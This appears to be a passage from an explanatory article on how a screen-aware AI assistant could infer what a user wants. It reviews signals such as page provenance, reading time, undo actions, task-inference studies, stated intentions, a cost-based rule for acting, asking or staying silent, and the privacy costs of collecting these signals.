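If an assistant recorded where each item on the screen came from, its developers could measure its accuracy separately for adverts, colleagues' messages and the user's own writing, and the assistant could use the record when guessing what the user wants. Other signals might also help, such as how long the user stays on a page, what they do next and what they say they are trying to do. Each helps with some of the six items in Ruth's half hour but has a drawback.

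### What caused a page to load

Web browsers already keep a simple record of how the user reached each page. Chrome's history labels each visit with a transition type. "Typed" means the user entered the address, and "link" means they clicked a link on another page. "Auto_subframe" is for content that loaded inside a page without the user requesting it, such as an advert. "Manual_subframe" is for embedded content that loads because of something the user did, according to Mozilla's *history.TransitionType*, which lists the same labels.

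If the shoe advert loaded in its own frame, the label would show that Ruth did not ask for it. The label wouldn't show whether she looked at the advert, but an assistant could safely ignore most adverts based on the label alone. This works less well when the publisher has built an advert into the page, because the browser has no separate load to label.

The other labels are less exact than they sound. Mozilla also uses "typed" when someone enters a few letters and picks one of the browser's suggestions. "Link" covers both a link that Ruth went looking for and one that Tom sent her. If Tom's message arrived in a separate app, the browser's history would begin when the laptop page opened and omit the most important fact, that Tom sent the link. A more useful record would follow the link between programs and show that Tom sent it, Ruth opened it and she then wrote back to him. From those facts,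 an assistant could reasonably guess that the laptop was for Tom.

A video that starts within a page may not count as a visit. But browsers also track whether the user has recently clicked or pressed a key on a page, which the HTML standard calls user activation, and they use this to block things like unrequested pop-up windows. An assistant with access to the same information could see that a click came just before the clip about bus lanes and that none came before the clip about the divorce, which began while Ruth was typing in a different window.

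Provenance is little help in working out what Ruth wanted from the column or the hotel form. She chose to open the column, but an admirer of its author would have done the same, and she typed her own name into the form.

### Reading time and return visits

Software can easily measure how long a page stays in front of someone, but the same number of seconds can mean very different things. Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, studied this using a 1990s Microsoft research system called LookOut, which analysed the email a person was reading and offered to open their calendar or fill in an appointment. Horvitz recorded how long several people spent on a message before they opened the calendar themselves.

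As messages got longer, the time people waited rose slowly at first, then steeply, then levelled off. Five seconds may be enough to read a two-line note but hardly enough to start on a long message, so an assistant should compare reading time with message length. LookOut could also learn its own user's timing.

These measurements show when people were ready to act on messages that led to a calendar entry. They don't show that a long stay means interest. Ruth stayed on the column for a long time because she was checking it for mistakes.

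Another useful signal is whether the user has read something yet. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment*, Nathani, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated phone on which one language model plays the user and another plays the assistant. The simulated user first sees a shortened notification, as on a real phone, while the assistant gets the full message. The assistant can then suggest a meeting before the user knows anyone has asked for one.

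The simulated users often set such suggestions aside and went to find out more. This happened with 15 to 29% of the suggestions from six of the seven assistants tested, and with 75% of those from the weakest. An assistant could avoid some of these mistakes by waiting until the user has opened the message, which an event log would usually show.

Nathani and colleagues also added irrelevant notifications, such as promotional emails, at rates of up to six a minute. The assistants made suggestions about as often as before, and the simulated users accepted about the same share of them, so the assistants probably did not often mistake a promotion for something the user wanted. Two of the stronger models, Gemini 3 Flash and GPT-5, completed fewer tasks as the noise increased, though. The result is encouraging, but a promotion written for a simulation may be easier to dismiss than an advert chosen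 for Daniel based on his searches.

Return visits may also help tell intent from exposure. Chrome counts how often a user has visited each address and how often they typed it. If Daniel types a hotel's address on five different days, he has made five decisions, whereas ten showings of an advert may reflect only one decision by an advertiser. Repeated visits can still mislead, as when a journalist watches extremist channels for her work.

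### Pauses, undo commands and a wandering mouse

In 1993, researchers at Microsoft began trying to infer what people wanted from how they used the mouse and keyboard. *The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 1998) describes how they first tested whether human experts could do it. People with varying experience worked on tasks in Excel while experts in another room watched a copy of the screen and typed advice. The users thought the advice came from an experimental help system, and the experts did not know what the tasks were.

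The experts could work out people's goals, but they were usually unsure and sometimes had to watch in confusion for a while first. When they guessed wrong, users took the bad advice seriously and began trying the features it mentioned, which made the experts think they had guessed correctly and give more advice of the same kind. An assistant could make the same mistake if it treats what a user does after a suggestion as independent evidence that the suggestion was right. The experts learned to offer advice less often and to begin it with phrases like "if you are trying to do x".

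From these sessions, the researchers identified several kinds of behaviour that seemed informative:

- searching through several menus or moving the mouse over things that do not respond
- selecting an object or staying on one part of a document
- pausing suddenly after a period of activity
- undoing an action, or closing a dialog box soon after opening it
- using many steps where a shortcut exists

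Undoing an action is an especially useful signal because it suggests that the person did not intend the result. Most other signals have several possible causes. In the researchers' model, a pause can mean that someone needs help or is distracted by something unrelated. Lumière therefore combined the signals. In one demonstration, it offered help after a user had searched several menus, selected the whole spreadsheet and paused.

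Lumière also gave older evidence less weight. Experts specified how long each action would stay relevant and how quickly its influence would then fade, sometimes with a half-life measured by the number of later actions. An assistant could treat Ruth's hotel form the same way, so that a form from six weeks ago would hardly affect its guesses. The assistant would still have to choose how quickly the form's influence should fade. Ruth gave up her weekend away in two minutes, but someone waiting for a manager's approval might need the form for a month.

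Horvitz and colleagues built the Excel prototype to demonstrate the idea, and users could adjust how confident the prototype had to be before offering help. A simpler descendant, the Office Assistant, shipped with Microsoft Office 97. It considered only a few recent actions, and it gave its inferences only when the user asked for help, without Lumière's method for deciding when to offer help unprompted.

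### Inferring a task from a sequence of actions

Language models can use the content of the screen as well as the pattern of clicks. *Identifying User Goals From UI Trajectories* (Berkovitch, Caduri and colleagues, 2025) tested this by reversing a common test for AI agents. Usually, an agent is given an instruction to carry out on a website or phone. In this study, models were given screenshots and actions from recordings of people carrying out instructions, and had to work out what each instruction was.

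A guess matched the original if completing either task would necessarily complete the other. It partially matched if this was true in only one direction. For example, buying the earliest train ticket to Edinburgh completes the task of buying a ticket to Edinburgh, but buying any ticket to Edinburgh might not complete the task of buying the earliest one. The table shows how people and two models did.

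| Recordings | Who guessed | Match | Partial match | No match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Websites | People | 80% | 13% | 7% |
| Websites | GPT-4 | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Websites | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 58% | 22% | 20% |
| Android phones | People | 76% | 22% | 2% |
| Android phones | GPT-4 | 59% | 19% | 22% |
| Android phones | Gemini 1.5 Pro | 57% | 26% | 17% |

The models date from 2024, and current ones would probably do better. The human results are less likely to become outdated, because some of the missing information was not in the recordings. In one case, the person was told to book a truck with 12-inch wheels. The only such truck was also the cheapest, and nothing the person did showed that the wheels mattered, so both human judges concluded that the person wanted the cheapest truck. In another, the task was to turn on a phone's Wi-Fi, but it was already on, so the recording looked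 like someone checking a setting.

Some of the models' mistakes came from hindsight. When the instruction was to read recent news about Apple stock, a model might answer that the user wanted to read a particular article, because the user had opened it. An assistant that makes this mistake could treat whatever a person ends up with as what they wanted from the start.

These recordings are also easier to interpret than everyday screen use, because the people in them were carrying out assigned tasks, like the students in Joachims and colleagues' study, and each website recording stayed within one site. Berkovitch and colleagues assumed that every recording ended in success. Before checking the guesses by hand, they discarded 17% of the Android examples and about 5% of the website examples, including those in which the person had not completed the task. They would have discarded a recording like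 Ruth's half-filled hotel form. The results therefore show that people and models can often tell what someone is doing, but not whether that person wants it for themselves or still wants it an hour later.

### Leaving guesses out of the record

Some members of the same Google team later split the work into two stages so that a small model could do it on a phone or laptop. As *Small models, big results* (Cohen and Halpern, 2026) explains, the model first summarises each action separately, using the screens just before and after it for context. Each summary includes the important details on the screen, what the user did and a guess at what the user was trying to accomplish. A second model then reads the summaries in order and writes one sentence describing the overall intent.

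Asking for the speculation made the summaries more complete, but passing it on to the second model could cause errors, and results improved when the researchers removed it. They also deleted details from the correct answers in the second model's training examples if those details were missing from the summaries, so that the model would not learn to make things up.

To score the results, they split each statement of intent into small facts, such as the two cities in "a flight from London to Kigali". They counted how many of the real facts the model found and how many of the facts it stated were correct. On the phone recordings, a small version of Gemini 1.5 did about as well with this method as the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro. The second model learned from datasets of the same general kind as Berkovitch and colleagues', so the result has the same limits.

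Keeping guesses separate could still help a screen-history assistant avoid unmarked guesses like those in the MacStories entry. For Ruth, the first stage would record that she copied three passages and would discard any speculation that she agreed with them. The second stage could then read those passages together with the sentence she wrote saying the author is mistaken.

### Asking for the aim first

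An assistant can avoid much of this guesswork by asking people what they are about to do. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes one such assistant, called INA. If a user types "study", for example, INA asks which subject and then which tools or resources they plan to use. Every two seconds after that, a language model uses a screenshot, the app's name and any web address to score how far the screen departs from the stated intention. If the user seems to be off task for at least four seconds, INA asks whether they would like to return to the task.

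The user's stated intention can separate uses of the same site that look alike in a simple log. On YouTube, a lecture fits an intention to study, but a celebrity interview usually does not. If the user says they want to rest, INA treats a work document as the distraction. If Ruth said she was writing a reply to the column, it would count as on task, and INA would not need to guess her opinion of bus lanes. Tom's laptop would count as off task, though she might not want INA to interrupt her while she helped a colleague.

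The researchers first tested INA's scores on recordings they had made themselves. They joined recordings of two different tasks, shuffled the pieces and kept the stated intention from only one. INA had to detect which pieces belonged to the other task. Judging by its reported scores, without any clarifying questions or feedback it flagged 63% of off-task moments and about 6% of on-task ones, a likelihood ratio of about 11. With a couple of short answers to clarifying questions, it flagged 75% and about 3%, a ratio of more than 20, which made its warnings about twice as informative. The test was fairly easy in one respect, because the second task was chosen at random and probably often had little in common with the first.

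Choi and colleagues then gave INA to 22 people, mostly students and job-seekers who had trouble with distractions. Each person used three programs in random order, for one week per program. One only recorded the screen, another asked for an intention at the start of each session and repeated it every 25 minutes, and the third was INA. The researchers could measure off-task time and how well people's activity matched their intention only when people had stated one.

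| Measure | Recording only | Simple reminder | INA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Time off task, estimated by a language model | – | 16.6% | 10.4% |
| How well activity matched the intention, rated by the user from 1 to 5 | – | 4.23 | 4.44 |
| Concentration over the week, from 1 to 5 | 2.90 | 3.34 | 3.74 |
| Freedom from disruption, from 1 to 5 | 3.91 | 3.91 | 3.09 |

The first row is weaker evidence than it looks because INA interrupted people when the language model's score was high, so they could lower the score by avoiding whatever triggered it, even if the model was wrong. The participants' own ratings are a better check, and they were also higher with INA, though only by about a fifth of a point. The correlation between the two measures was −0.196, so sessions with lower model scores tended to get only slightly higher ratings. Most ratings were high, which leaves less room for a strong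 correlation. Participants also knew that the researchers were evaluating an AI assistant for staying focused.

The simple reminder did fairly well without using screen content. More than three-quarters of participants said in interviews that typing an intention into it had helped them. But asking for an intention also changes the behaviour an assistant is meant to interpret. Someone who has just typed "write the report" may browse less than usual for the rest of the morning.

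A stated intention can also go out of date. If Daniel sits down to book a flight and then decides to take the train, INA might flag the railway's website as a distraction. INA lets users mark a warning as wrong and applies the correction for the rest of the day, but some participants complained that they had to keep making the same correction.

### When to act, ask or stay silent

Even with better signals, an assistant will often be unsure what someone wants. Whether it should do something anyway depends on the costs and benefits as well as the probability. Shaikh and colleagues use a rule for this in Gumbo, based on Horvitz's earlier work. Let p be the probability that the user would want a particular suggestion, B the benefit of a wanted suggestion, C_FP the cost of an unwanted one and C_FN the cost of missing a wanted one. The average results are then

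value of acting = pB − (1 − p)C_FP

value of staying silent = −pC_FN

Acting is better when the first is greater than the second. Moving all the terms with p to one side gives p(B + C_FP + C_FN) > C_FP, so the assistant should act only if

p > C_FP / (B + C_FP + C_FN)

For example, an assistant might be deciding whether to interrupt Daniel with a list of hotels in Lisbon. If B is 2, C_FP is 5 and C_FN is 1, the threshold is 5/8, or 62.5%. After the advert appears, the probability that he wants a hotel is about 6%, so the assistant should stay silent. After he types the search, the probability is about 75%, which seems high enough to interrupt him.

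However, someone who wants a hotel may not want a list of hotels at that moment. If only four in five people who want a hotel would welcome the list, p falls to 60% and the assistant should stay silent after all.

The assistant could also ask. If a question costs the user c in time and attention, and they answer honestly, then

value of asking = pB − c

Asking is better than staying silent when p is above c/(B + C_FN), and better than acting when p is below 1 − c/C_FP. With c at 0.5, the assistant should ask whenever p is between about 17% and 90%. The next table does not distinguish between wanting a hotel and wanting the list.

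| What the assistant has observed | p | Act | Stay silent | Ask |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The advert | 6% | −4.58 | **−0.06** | −0.38 |
| The typed search | 75% | 0.25 | −0.75 | **1.00** |
| The typed search, after Daniel has mentioned a conference in Lisbon | 99% | **1.93** | −0.99 | 1.48 |

The search makes acting better than staying silent, but asking a short question is better than either. The question avoids a one-in-four chance of an unwanted interruption, which would be ten times as bad as the question. If questions become more burdensome, the range in which they are worthwhile shrinks. In this example, it disappears when c reaches 1.875, because the two limits then meet at 62.5%.

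Horvitz built these three choices into LookOut. The system was trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate, from an email's text, how likely the reader was to want the calendar. It then acted, asked or did nothing, and users could set the two thresholds between these choices. If a user ignored a question, LookOut withdrew it after a delay that depended on how likely they were to want help.

The harm from acting wrongly or failing to act also changes during the day. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when someone is concentrating on something else, and less when they have a large screen with room for another window. A person in a hurry may lose more if the assistant fails to help. If Daniel were giving a presentation and C_FP rose from 5 to 15, the threshold for acting rather than staying silent would rise to 83%, and the search would no longer be enough evidence to act.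 If the assistant were about to buy a non-refundable room, C_FP might be 100 and the threshold 97%.

In practice, all these numbers are estimates. Gumbo uses a language model to estimate the benefits and drawbacks, and Shaikh and colleagues found that too many suggestions still got through. The rule judges each suggestion separately, but a tenth interruption in an hour is usually more annoying than the first, so they limited Gumbo to one suggestion a minute. They also left irreversible steps, such as ordering a suit, to the user. The probability may be wrong too. If an assistant counts ten showings of an advert as ten pieces of evidence, its estimate of the probability that Daniel wants the hotel will be close to 100%, and it will interrupt him.

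### What the signals cost the user

INA took a screenshot every two seconds, and participants ran each program for an average of 2.9 hours a day. This comes to about 5,200 screenshots per person per day. The researchers masked sensitive details before storing the images, but about half of the participants still raised privacy concerns. One felt uneasy when INA recognised a private chat and told them not to get distracted.

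Another participant turned INA off when making payments. This was sensible, but it removed some of the best evidence of what people want, since people seldom pay for something by accident. If users pause collection whenever they shop, bank or write to friends, the assistant's record may consist mostly of the pages they cared about least.

Some signals need more surveillance than others. Continuous gaze tracking usually needs a camera pointed at the user's face. A provenance label can be much less intrusive, because an assistant that knows an item is an advert can avoid storing its content. Cohen and Halpern's method can also keep the screenshots on the user's device, although a detailed record there is still dangerous if someone steals it.

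Questions take up users' attention, as the disruption ratings for INA suggest. Participants complained about the number of interruptions, and one got frustrated answering the clarifying questions at the start of every session. Ruth would probably be more annoyed by an assistant that asked about all six items in her half hour than by one that guessed wrongly about the shoes.

### The six items again

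The last table compares the signals as applied to Ruth's half hour. "Tested" means a study has measured the signal with real people when used for roughly this purpose, though not necessarily in a screen-history assistant. "Plausible" means there is good reason to expect the signal to help, but only indirect evidence.

| Item | Provenance | Reading time, cursor or gaze | Actions before and after | Stated aim | A question |
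| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Advert | Plausible: shows that she did not request it | Tested: gaze shows whether she looked | Plausible: a later search for shoes would suggest interest | Plausible: shoes have nothing to do with her reply | Plausible, but rarely worth the interruption |
| Autoplayed clip | Plausible: shows that no click started it | Plausible: gaze would show whether she watched | Plausible: she was typing elsewhere | Plausible: INA's tests covered whole screens, not a clip in a corner | Plausible, but rarely worth the interruption |
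| Notification | Plausible: shows which app sent it | Plausible: a quick dismissal suggests little interest | Tested: a switch within 15 seconds usually follows from the alert | Plausible: lunch is a separate aim | Plausible, but adds a second interruption |
| Tom's laptop | Plausible: shows that Tom sent the link | Plausible, but weak: she would read carefully either way | Plausible: she sent her answer to Tom | Plausible: she could say that she is helping Tom | Plausible: she could say whom it is for |
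| Column | Plausible: shows that she chose to open it, not that she agrees | Plausible for attention, not for agreement | Plausible: her own draft says that the author is mistaken | Tested for relevance to a task, not for agreement | Tested: surveys have asked people whether they wanted individual posts |
| Booking form | Plausible: shows that she typed the details | Plausible, but weak: a pause at the price has many causes | Plausible: a confirmation email or a return to the form would help | Plausible, until she changes her mind | Plausible, unless she is undecided |
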